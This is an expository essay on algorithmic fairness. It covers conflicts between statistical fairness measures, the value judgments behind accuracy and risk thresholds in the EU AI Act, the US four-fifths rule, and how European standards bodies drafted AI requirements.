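The proofs show that the measures conflict. To conclude that fairness conflicts with itself, one must also assume that each measure expresses something fairness requires, or at least a legitimate value. That assumption does not follow from the arithmetic. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the premise for nearly all the measures. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who each receive a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B, and somebody has to predict whose coins will land heads. The best method is to read the labels and predict heads whenever the chance is above 50%. The predictions don't depend on which room a person is in, so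 Hedden considers the method perfectly fair to the people in both.

The table shows what happens if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12, of which 9 correct | 10, of which 6 correct |
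| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The coins in room B are closer to even, so their flips are harder to predict. The two rooms have equal base rates, but they differ in precision, in both error rates, and in the share of people predicted to get heads. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that people have proposed, and this fair method violates all of them except calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

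If Hedden is right, the theorems show that a calibrated system will usually break other rules, but fairness never required it to follow them, so the theorems don't show that fairness is impossible. But even calibration can conflict with another popular demand, that a system ignore which group people belong to. Hedden imagines people with unlabelled coins, which have a 10% chance of landing heads for everyone in room A and a 30% chance for everyone in room B. The predictor can then be calibrated only by using the room. He would be inclined to give up the demand to ignore groups, but other people would not.

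The most direct reply is that people differ from coins in ways that matter morally. A coin's label describes that coin alone, but a lender usually predicts what an applicant will do from the records of similar people. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a paper she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that predictions based on other people's records may have to meet fairness conditions that do not apply to predictions based on information about the individual alone.

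Hedden's argument has a second version that partly meets this reply. In it, a well-calibrated credit model scores real borrowers, who are assigned to the two rooms by lot. Error rates may still differ between the rooms, but the model would not treat anyone unfairly on account of their room. Hedden accepts that race and gender are unlike rooms, because they have been the basis of oppression and affect people's circumstances. But he says one fair case that breaks a rule is enough to show that fairness does not always require that rule.

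That is a sound argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. But it is little help in judging how often they indicate unfairness between groups with a history like that of Black and white Americans. Hedden accepts that violating a fairness criterion can be evidence that something is wrong, and that people may use a fair prediction to make unjust decisions.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that helps explain why people disagree about the measures. They call a decision rule unfair if groups defined by traits such as race have different prospects of benefit or harm even when their members are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes. To apply the principle, someone has to say what justifies giving one applicant a loan and not another. If the justification is that she would repay, then everyone who would repay should face the same chance of refusal, which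 favours equal error rates. If it is her risk of default, as far as the lender can reasonably estimate it today, then applicants with equal estimated risk should get the same answer, which favours calibration and one cutoff for everybody. The choice between these justifications is moral, and more data would not settle it.

Satisfying these measures can also have bad effects. In the lending example, the lender could equalise the false positive rates by refusing another 120 good borrowers in group 2, which would help no one in group 1. In the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel says that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and that calibration gives little assurance that decisions are equitable. A lender could give everyone in a poor district a score equal to the district's average default rate, and then refuse them all. The scores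 would be calibrated, but the lender would have ignored evidence that many of the residents were good borrowers.

### Belief and action

Deborah Hellman, a US law professor, thinks Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's concern different things and so are not rival ideas of fairness. Northpointe's measure, equal precision, bears on what a judge should believe, because a judge does not know how far to believe a flag that is less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones. The error rates ProPublica compared bear on what the judge should do with the score. Hellman considers equal precision a poor measure of fairness, because fairness usually concerns how people treat each other.

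Hellman sides with ProPublica only in part. She looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures this was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so COMPAS erred towards suspicion of Black defendants and leniency towards white defendants. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself, because the data may be biased or the system may be adding to an earlier injustice.

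The coin example supports her caution, since the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B although nobody has done anything unfair. But Hedden gives a reason to doubt her sharp line between belief and action. Some philosophers think a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club assumes a Black man is a member of staff. If they are right, a score that leads judges to think worse of one group without good reason could be unfair even before any judge acts on it.

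Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate. A system might predict better if it could use race to decide which other facts to rely on. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones. Many designers assume that US discrimination law forbids this, but she argues that the law is less of an obstacle than they think. Greater accuracy would also reduce the mathematical conflict, because perfect prediction is one of the theorem's exceptions. Her remedy would still take a side in another disagreement about fairness, because some people object to any use of race.

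### Looking beyond the measure

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green attributes the whole dispute to too narrow a focus. He calls the usual approach "formal" fairness, which compares how people fare at a single point of decision. A college that judges all applicants by their grades and test scores can treat them alike at that point and still reproduce the inequality of the schools they attended. Green argues that this approach leads directly to the impossibility theorems and leaves reformers to choose between measures of fairness, none of which would change the conditions that produced the inequality.

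He instead proposes "substantive" fairness, which focuses on social hierarchies. On this view, reformers should reduce both the inequalities between people before a decision and the harm to those it goes against. In lending, that might mean helping people in poor districts build savings and making sure that refused applicants can still get emergency loans.

Reducing inequality can bring base rates closer together, which shrinks the conflict between the fairness measures. Making a refusal less harmful does not shrink the conflict, but it makes the errors matter less.

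Hedden reaches a practical conclusion similar to Green's, although unlike Green he thinks the predictive system may already be perfectly fair. He compares the problem to a city that charges drivers to reduce traffic and finds that the charge falls hardest on the poor. The city could exempt poor drivers, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, he says, people should not expect a predictive system to repair society by itself.

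Some of the limits of this approach are practical. Hedden points out that a private company selling a prediction system cannot reform the tax code, and a local government may not be able to either. A lender that has to answer applications this week must use some cutoff while base rates still differ. People may also disagree about which inequalities are unjust and who should pay to reduce them, so a wider view can add more disputes about values than it avoids.

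In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes further than Green in one respect. He argues that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair misses the point, because their statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. He wants researchers to examine systems within the organisations that use them. For COMPAS, that would mean finding out whether judges followed the scores and how long the defendants it flagged spent in jail. Two courts could use the same scores with the same error rates and detain very different numbers of people.

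Some complaints do not concern groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a system treats one person relative to others, from non-comparative ones. If a lender refuses a woman because it has mixed up her records with someone else's, it has wronged her even if it makes this mistake equally often in every group, and none of the four measures would reveal the wrong.

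### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

The conflict also lets organisations pick whichever measure makes their system look fair. Meding (2025) warns of this "fairness hacking" in *It's complicated*, a study of the EU's AI Act. For example, the owner of the lending model above could truthfully advertise equal precision and leave out the error rates.

Before 2016, defendants in Broward County had little chance of discovering a similar gap. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk assessment methods with a colleague, told ProPublica that she had found no substantial set of US studies on whether such scores were racially biased. The dispute over which measure to use became public only after reporters obtained thousands of records and did the calculations themselves.

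Under a checklist that required fairness without defining it, Northpointe could have claimed success on precision and ProPublica could have claimed failure on error rates. The checklist's drafters would have had to say which inequality to accept, or leave that decision to whoever applied it, because no fallible system can achieve exact equality on both measures when base rates differ.

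## Who decides how accurate, fair or transparent is enough?

Engineers have to make several value judgments before a test can show that a system is accurate enough, even though accuracy looks like a more technical matter than fairness. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

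High-risk systems include many used in education and law enforcement, as well as medical devices that already need an outside safety check. In most cases, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, known as the provider, assesses its own compliance. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices the provider has to make: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to carry them out, and what result is good enough. Its example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

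### Four choices about a melanoma detector

The example begins with a melanoma-detection app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is rare, so that figure alone is weak evidence that the app is useful. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, a system that labels everyone healthy is right about 9,980 of them, or 99.8%, and a far more useful detector can have lower accuracy.

| | Never reports melanoma | Finds most melanomas |
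|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Healthy people flagged, of 9,980 | 0 | 499 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% |

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Recall leaves out false alarms, and precision leaves out missed cancers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sick people and the share of healthy people whom the system classifies correctly. It gives the useless detector a poor score, but it also contains a hidden weighting. One missed melanoma here lowers the score as much as 499 false alarms do, because there are 499 healthy people for every sick one. If the disease were twice as common, a miss would count for about half as much, though it would harm the patient just as much.

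A provider that uses several measures also has to balance them. The popular F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. A detector with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 0.64, and so does one with the figures reversed, although the first misses 10 of every 100 melanomas and the second misses 50. Developers can adjust the formula to favour recall, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the adjustment has complicated effects, so even someone who knew how much more recall mattered would struggle to choose the right setting. Reporting the two measures separately is clearer, but the provider then needs a pass mark for each.

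The choice of test data can change the result as much as the choice of measure. Suppose a detector finds 95% of melanomas on light skin and 60% on dark skin. On a test set with 180 melanomas on light skin and 20 on dark skin, its recall is 91.5%. On a set with 100 of each, it is 77.5%. The first set may match the population better, while the second gives dark-skinned patients equal weight. Developers can keep age, gender and ethnicity each in proportion, but they need a very large dataset to do this for every combination. If they balance each trait only separately, they may never notice that the detector works badly for Black women, for example.

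Finally, the provider has to set the threshold. It could compare the detector with dermatologists, but would have to choose between the average dermatologist and the best. The threshold also depends on the detector's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that a detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supports family doctors might not need to. Test results are also uncertain. If recall is about 90%, with a plausible range of 84% to 96%, the detector meets an 88% threshold on the central estimate but not at the bottom of the range.

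### How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?

Many detectors estimate the probability that a mole is melanoma, and somebody has to choose how high that probability must be for the patient to go to a dermatologist. This *cut-off* is applied to each patient and is different from the threshold for the system as a whole.

The best cut-off depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let p be the probability of melanoma, C_FP the cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary examination, and C_FN the cost of a miss. Referring the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending her home has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Referral therefore has the lower expected cost when

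(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. The formula applies when the probabilities are calibrated and correct decisions carry no penalty.

Two doctors can therefore accept that a mole has a 4% chance of being melanoma and still disagree about what to do. A doctor who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless examination will refer the patient, while one who thinks it is 9 times as bad will send her home. Data on the detector's accuracy can't settle this. The doctors can learn from medical research how much a late diagnosis shortens lives, but not how many needless examinations are worth accepting to prevent one.

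Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar method, in which developers multiply the penalty for one kind of mistake by a chosen factor. They note that some people would reject any such factor, because setting one means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. But a hospital that refuses to name a ratio still needs a cut-off. If it refers patients at a 2% risk and wants to minimise total harm, it is acting as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm. It may have chosen 2% for another reason, such as the number of patients its dermatologists can see, in which case who goes unexamined depends on the size of its staff.

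The cut-off also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Suppose a lender loses $9,000 when a borrower defaults and forgoes $1,000 of profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it counts only its own costs, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. If it also counted $2,000 of harm to each refused applicant who would have repaid, the cut-off would rise to 3,000/(3,000 + 9,000), or 25%, and applicants with a risk between 10% and 25% would get loans.

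In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare two systems with opposite priorities. A filter that selects videos for children should avoid selecting harmful ones, even if it also rejects many harmless ones. A shop may want its shoplifting detector to catch most thieves, even if it also raises false alarms. The shop might think differently if it had to consider the harm to the innocent customers it stops.

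Their main subject is robustness, which Article 15 requires alongside accuracy. Roughly, a system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change. To test for this, a provider has to specify which aspect of performance must hold up, under which changes, and how much loss is tolerable. Deliberate tampering is a serious danger for a self-driving car but may not matter for a system that forecasts the spread of a virus, so both could be called robust after entirely different tests.

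### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators chose a number. In the 1970s, several federal agencies policed discrimination in hiring, and their guidelines on the tests employers gave applicants differed. In 1978, four agencies issued joint guidelines that include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

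The 80% figure was a tool for directing enforcement. Raghavan and Kim explain that employers had to prove a test's validity only if it had an adverse impact, so the agencies needed a way to identify such tests. The agencies called the ratio a "rule of thumb" for finding serious discrepancies. California had already put an 80% test in its guidelines in 1972. Neither history gives a moral reason to think that a ratio of 0.79 is unfair and one of 0.81 is fair. But proving validity was complicated and expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to keep the ratio above 80%.

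The minimum ratio of approval rates chosen would determine whether the lender passes in the case of the two groups of loan applicants whose error rates could not all be equal. The lender approves 50% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, a ratio of 0.625, so it would fail if the minimum were 0.8 and pass if it were 0.6. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it could reach 0.8 by approving another 140 people in group 1 or refusing another 175 in group 2.

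The result also depends on whether one compares approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, which passes easily, but people in the first group are two and a half times as likely to be refused.

Small numbers cause another problem for the four-fifths rule. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men. US courts therefore don't treat the rule as decisive. They often ask whether a difference could have arisen by chance, using a conventional significance level such as 10%, 5% or 1%. This handles small samples better, but it replaces one convention with another, and a judge who insists on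 1% demands stronger evidence from complainants.

Regulators can also change their minds. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the four agencies, plans to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The same hiring figures could then count as evidence of adverse impact at one agency but not at another.

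European courts have mostly described unlawful disparities in words rather than numbers. Mittelstadt (2024), in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, collects phrases they have used, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women". He thinks it would be difficult, if not impossible, to turn these into thresholds. He advises Europe's equality bodies, which are public agencies that combat discrimination, to make sure that providers look for gaps between many groups and use several fairness measures. He advises them against seeking one set of tests for all systems. A court can fit a phrase like "far more" to the facts of a case, but an employer can't use it to check a system in advance. The four-fifths rule gives employers a number to check against, but it is harder to adapt to a particular case. New York City's hiring law uses the same kind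 of ratio but sets no pass mark.

### Transparent to whom, and about what?

A transparency requirement is even harder to reduce to a number, because a document that satisfies one reader may be useless to another. A refused borrower may want to know which facts counted against her and what she could change. An auditor needs the error rates for each group. Mittelstadt points out that the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation without specifying what an explanation is. The Act also gives equality bodies the right to see the provider's documentation, if their government has named them for the purpose.

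Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo found similar gaps in military guidance. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (2024), they list the choice of transparency mechanisms among five areas where writers of guidance must make value judgments. They criticise a guide in which the US Defense Innovation Unit asks project teams whether they have identified their stakeholders but gives no criteria for who counts as one. Teams that consulted only their own officers and teams that consulted civilians could both answer yes. Blanchard and colleagues object that such guidance leaves ethical decisions to individual developers and operators, who may lack the expertise to make them.

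More disclosure can also do harm. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes how attackers can use explanations to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. One common method explains a decision by fitting a simpler model to similar cases. The simpler model may come out differently if the original model was trained on that person's record. If a hospital trained the original model only on its cancer patients, an attacker who finds that the person's record was used also learns that the person was a cancer patient.

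### When improving one attribute damages another

Jesse Cresswell, a researcher at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, looked for conflicts among five attributes: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability, and the ability to report how uncertain a prediction is. In each of the ten possible pairs, he found cases where a method for improving either attribute made the other worse.

A widely used method for protecting privacy can make a model less fair. It limits how much any one record can influence the model during training, and adds random noise. The limit most affects records that the model predicts badly, because they would normally have the most influence. Those records often come from small groups, so the model becomes less accurate for these groups relative to everyone else. Trying to make a model fairer can in turn threaten privacy, because a developer who wants to compare groups usually has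 to collect data on race, gender or age. Making a model more robust can also weaken privacy. Cresswell cites a test of six defences against manipulated inputs, all of which made it easier to discover whose records were in the training data.

He was looking for harmful interactions and says there are helpful ones too. His examples suggest that conflicts are common with current methods, but some may be avoidable, and he asks theorists to work out which are unavoidable.

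A checklist with separate boxes for privacy and fairness doesn't help a developer decide how much accuracy for a small group to give up for better privacy. Cresswell advises teams to rank the attributes for each application before building it, in consultation with users and the people the system will judge. Publishing the ranking would also make it harder for a company to decide after testing that the attribute it scored best on matters most.

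### Can a risk to rights have a number?

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk to health, safety and fundamental rights at an acceptable level. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which seems like something a provider could calculate, but some legal scholars think measuring the value of a right is contradictory. The European Commission said in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

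Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that regulators need some way to compare risks unless they treat every system alike. But they find that each part of the Act's definition of risk is open to interpretation.

The probability of harm depends on what counts as an event. If a single conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming someone, the risk looks negligible. Over a million conversations, the expected number of harms is ten, and at least one is almost certain. A provider that bases its estimate only on recorded harms could put the probability at zero by collecting little data.

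Severity is harder to measure. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad, but it makes little sense to put a price on freedom of expression or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness. People may agree on a ranking more easily than on a price, but the ratio in the cut-off formula can't be calculated from a ranking, which doesn't measure how much worse one harm is than another.

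There is more than one way to combine the likelihood and severity of a harm. If a provider multiplies them, a 0.1% chance of a harm with severity 1,000 counts the same as a 50% chance of a harm with severity 2. Gasiola and colleagues think the EU's AI Act fits better with a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators ask how serious an interference would be before they consider how likely it is. They also think regulators must weigh a system's purpose. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, for instance, except for medical or safety reasons.

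Gasiola and colleagues call the choice of method for estimating risk political and worry about leaving it to companies. In some cases, a provider can avoid the high-risk category by judging that its own system poses no significant risk, so it has a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lowest estimate. They call this "risk hacking" and propose requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would at least show how much the result depends on the method.

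### The case for leaving the number open

Legislators could try to prevent this by writing thresholds into the law, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the Act covers systems too varied for any uniform measure or threshold to suit them all. A rule requiring 90% recall might be too weak for a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists, and needlessly strict for one that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer. Fixed numbers could also become outdated as the technology improves.

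A law that leaves a term such as "accuracy" open can still require a record that others can examine. Under the AI Act, providers must document which accuracy measures they used, justify them, and report accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. If a provider also wrote that it had treated a missed melanoma as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer could ask why it had not chosen 99. If the documentation is not enough, an equality body with access to it can ask the market regulator to arrange further tests.

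Reviewers have so far had little to compare a provider's reasons with. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or court decisions clarifying what level of accuracy is appropriate, and they expected the European standards then in draft to leave most value judgments to providers. Tamponi and colleagues worry that this freedom makes the choice of tests arbitrary. They propose general standards for shared terms, more specific ones for each field, and a repository where providers can compare methods. The maker of a melanoma detector could then start from tests suited to medical imaging, but would still have to defend its choice of cut-off.

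Even a careful defence of the provider's trade-off may never reach the patients it affects. The right to request the documentation belongs to public authorities, so a patient whose cancer the detector missed would depend on one of them to ask how the provider had weighed missed cancers against false alarms.

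## What happened when a standards body had to write the requirements

The EU's AI Act doesn't say how accurate or unbiased a high-risk system has to be, but companies need to know what to build and test. A joint committee of two private standards organisations had the job of writing more detailed requirements. Its members had to decide which disputed questions to answer themselves and which to leave to the companies using their standards.

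### Laws that leave the details to standards

Since 1985, the EU has kept most technical detail out of its product laws. A law states "essential requirements", and private organisations write *harmonised standards* that explain how to meet them. EU toy law, for example, bans parts small enough to swallow or inhale from toys for children under three. Under the harmonised standard, an inspector puts a part into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and the toy fails if the part fits entirely inside.

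The European Commission described the rest of the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. It reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers.

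Companies may ignore a harmonised standard and prove their compliance another way. But Gornet, whose thesis follows European AI rules from ethics charters to standards, observes that such standards are often mandatory in practice. The AI Act gives makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, a further incentive to apply them, because they can then assess their own compliance instead of needing an outside body to do it.

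Few people dispute the purpose of the toy test, but the AI Act is the first EU product-safety law to put fundamental rights on an equal footing with health and safety. The Commission asked for standards that would help to minimise risks to both. The European Ombudsman's office pointed out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the standards organisations would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The precedent was discouraging, because the Commission had earlier requested privacy standards to support the EU's data protection law but, Gornet notes, never cited them in the Official Journal.

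### What counts as consensus

Standards organisations work by consensus. They define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process meant to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. Once a European committee has a draft, the public can comment on it, and the national standards bodies then vote.

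A member who stops objecting may still dislike the text, so consensus in this sense is closer to settlement than to agreement. It can also favour vague wording. For example, the five committee members who wanted to limit a lender's false positive rate to 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 20% would choose 15% by majority vote. But if each member keeps opposing any figure more than 4 points from their own, no figure survives, because the member who wants 10% blocks everything above 14% and the member who wants 20% blocks everything below 16%. "The provider shall set an appropriate limit and record its reasons" might survive, because it doesn't rule out any member's figure.

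If each member would tolerate a gap of 5 points, all of them would accept 15%. Consensus therefore favours vagueness when members' positions are far apart relative to how much they will compromise. Some members may also object to vagueness itself. A company that wants to know in advance whether its product will pass has reason to prefer a number, even one it considers slightly too strict.

### From a list of principles to a committee

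CEN and CENELEC first set up a focus group on AI. In a 2020 road map, the group promised standards that "respect fundamental values and human rights". In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC created a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards body, such as AFNOR in France. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, and amended it in 2025. The ten subjects in the original request, such as data governance, transparency and human oversight, correspond to requirements for high-risk systems.

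The seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the EU's expert group published in 2019 also influenced the Act. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to write general principles taken from them into the law itself, but the final Act mentions the seven requirements only in its preamble.

The Commission's request had treated trustworthiness as a theme running through all the standards, but a JTC 21 working group on "foundational and societal aspects" began a separate "AI trustworthiness framework". The committee's experts intended it to cover seven of the ten subjects, a breadth that Gornet calls uncommon for a technical standard. The framework became prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), with one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. Other drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18283 on bias.

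The committee was also behind an international one. By November 2024, a joint committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 31 AI standards and had 36 more under way. The only AI standards CEN and CENELEC had published by then were adopted from ISO and IEC.

### Standards that read like charters

To find out how standards treat fairness, Gornet built a database of standards on AI ethics and fairness from many organisations and read a selection closely. She found that ethics charters often divide fairness into three broad subjects: bias, accessibility and participation. Some standards, much like charters, cover fairness along with many other principles. Others narrow it to the quality of data and the reduction of bias. A lender could comply with one of these narrower standards even if blind applicants could not use its website. Gornet concludes that fairness lost some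 of its meaning as it moved from ethics into law and standards.

She also sorted AI standards by what they contain.

| Type of standard | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Processes an organisation should have, such as risk management | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Ethical framework | Possible harms and general recommendations | ISO/IEC 24368 |
| Trustworthiness framework | Properties a system should have, with general recommendations | JTC 21's trustworthiness framework |
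| Technical report | Definitions, measures and methods | ISO/IEC 24027, on bias |
| Performance | A chosen measure or test, or a minimum result | None |

The answer to the question the AI Act leaves open would go in the empty row. ISO/IEC 24027 provides formulas for measuring bias but doesn't specify which to use. Gornet says that when a standard of this kind does contain a requirement, it may only be that companies "shall choose the best metric in their context".

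She attributes this to standards organisations "playing it safe". They keep their documents general to avoid hard choices about values, so the standards repeat the charters they were meant to make precise. She thinks the trustworthiness framework is at risk of doing the same.

That last point is a forecast, because Gornet finished the thesis in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, when the committee was still drafting its main European standards. Most of the finished documents she could examine therefore came from elsewhere. The general wording also has explanations other than caution, some of which she gives herself. One is the variety of systems the AI Act covers. Readers can't tell from a vague text whether its drafters were avoiding a disagreement or couldn't find a number that fit every case.

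Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts and took part in CEN and CENELEC's work herself. She found that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could pay for it. Academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money, and were often frustrated. The law's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time.

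The experts disagreed about whether the procedures were too complicated or newcomers just needed time to learn them, and about what kinds of people the committee should recruit. They also disagreed about whether industry's large presence could make the standards practical or give companies control of them. These are mostly disputes about how to run a standards committee, and don't show how the experts would have voted on a limit for unequal error rates. But they affect how to read a consensus, because someone has to attend meetings for months or years to sustain an objection. If a charity's only expert runs out of money, her objection may disappear without anyone having answered it.

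The experts' disagreement over international standards is closer to a disagreement about values. Adopting those standards could save time, but Europe could lose control over its own rules. Gornet cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who found that most tests for bias in AI are based on US law and don't meet the requirements of European discrimination law. A committee that used such a test to meet a deadline would also be adopting the American value choice behind it.

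### Should a standard say how much bias is too much?

Gornet does not want standards to fill the empty row, at least for fairness. She argues that a standard can define measures and how to compute them, but should not specify which definition of fairness suits a particular use, how much unfairness is tolerable, or how much accuracy to give up for more fairness.

Her reasons are practical, legal and political. An AI system's performance in a test depends heavily on the situation and on its training data, so a fixed pass mark means less than it would for a fireproof door. A limit on unfairness would also amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and companies that met it could declare their systems "fair enough" and stop improving them. Weighing one fundamental right against another is a job for legislators and judges, who might regard a fairness limit as interference.

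Safety standards also permit some harm. A door that resists fire for 30 minutes will not save someone who needs 40, and whoever chose the figure accepted that. Gornet acknowledges that such standards protect the right to life, but thinks they conflict less with the role of judges. She also cites the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, who argue that people can observe and measure safety risks, whereas rights are political constructs whose protection depends on context. For example, people dispute what counts as discrimination much more often than what counts as a burn.

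Even so, a numerical threshold can trigger scrutiny without making discrimination below it acceptable. US regulators used the four-fifths rule to decide which hiring tests deserved scrutiny. A European standard could likewise require companies to explain gaps between groups above a set size, while leaving courts free to rule against smaller ones. That would answer Gornet's legal objection better than her practical one, since somebody would still have to find a figure that made sense for very different systems.

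She proposes disclosure instead. NIST, the US standards agency, tests face recognition systems from dozens of manufacturers and publishes the results on several measures, and the manufacturers compete to do well. Standards could similarly help other companies report comparable scores.

The choice of score still affects which system looks better. Suppose one face recognition system wrongly matches 1% of people in three groups and 9% in a fourth, while another wrongly matches 3% in all four. Both average 3%, so the averages would hide the first system's higher error rate for the fourth group. Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served would expose it, but Gornet warns that this kind of measure can change completely after a slight change in the test.

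Buyers can use such scores to choose between products, but a loan applicant cannot choose the lender's model, and somebody must still decide whether its scores are good enough. Gornet would leave that decision to regulators and judges, who can look at the particular case. Until a case reaches them, the company's decision stands. Gornet also recommends writing standards for particular uses, which could be more specific than a single standard for all of AI.

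### Bias that the provider does not want

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, partly lets companies decide which bias counts as unwanted. Its published scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording covers the system's provider and the organisation that uses the system, but not the people the system judges.

The lender in the earlier example passed the four-fifths rule, but its model refused 40% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 10% in the other. This gap is the main problem if the specification names unequal error rates as the unwanted bias, but it falls outside that part of the scope if the specification names unequal approval rates. The wording also leaves unclear what happens when the deployer wants to remove a bias and the provider does not.

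A company cannot escape the law by writing a narrow specification. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It is also sensible to mention specifications, because engineers may call any systematic difference a bias, even an intended one, and somebody has to say which differences are faults. A tool that screens for breast cancer, for example, should not treat men and women alike.

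Beyond the legal minimum, the clause leaves companies to decide which biases are unwanted. Anyone can read this in the published scope, but the companies' specifications are harder to access. A refused applicant would need to see the lender's specification to learn which biases it had decided were unwanted.

Products that comply with EU safety law carry the CE mark, and AI systems that meet the Act's high-risk requirements will carry it too. The mark could make the choice even harder to see, because it would look the same whichever kind of bias the company had decided to measure. Gornet cites research showing that people struggle to understand what it means. Many take it as a guarantee of quality, although a product can carry it without approval from any public authority, and breast implants that carried it turned out to be seriously defective. She fears that people will read a CE mark on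 an AI system as proof that the system respects their rights.

### What the Commission checks

The Commission plans to review each finished AI standard against a checklist of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and let companies demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. It should not interpret the law or repeat it inappropriately.

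It is hard to write a fairness requirement that meets all of these at once, as three possible instructions to a lender suggest.

| Possible requirement | Difficulty under the criteria |
|---|---|
| Prevent bias that leads to unlawful discrimination | Largely repeats the law |
| Keep false positive rates within 5 percentage points across groups | Arguably interprets the law, by deciding how much inequality it allows |
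| Choose suitable measures and limits | Leaves the choice to the lender |

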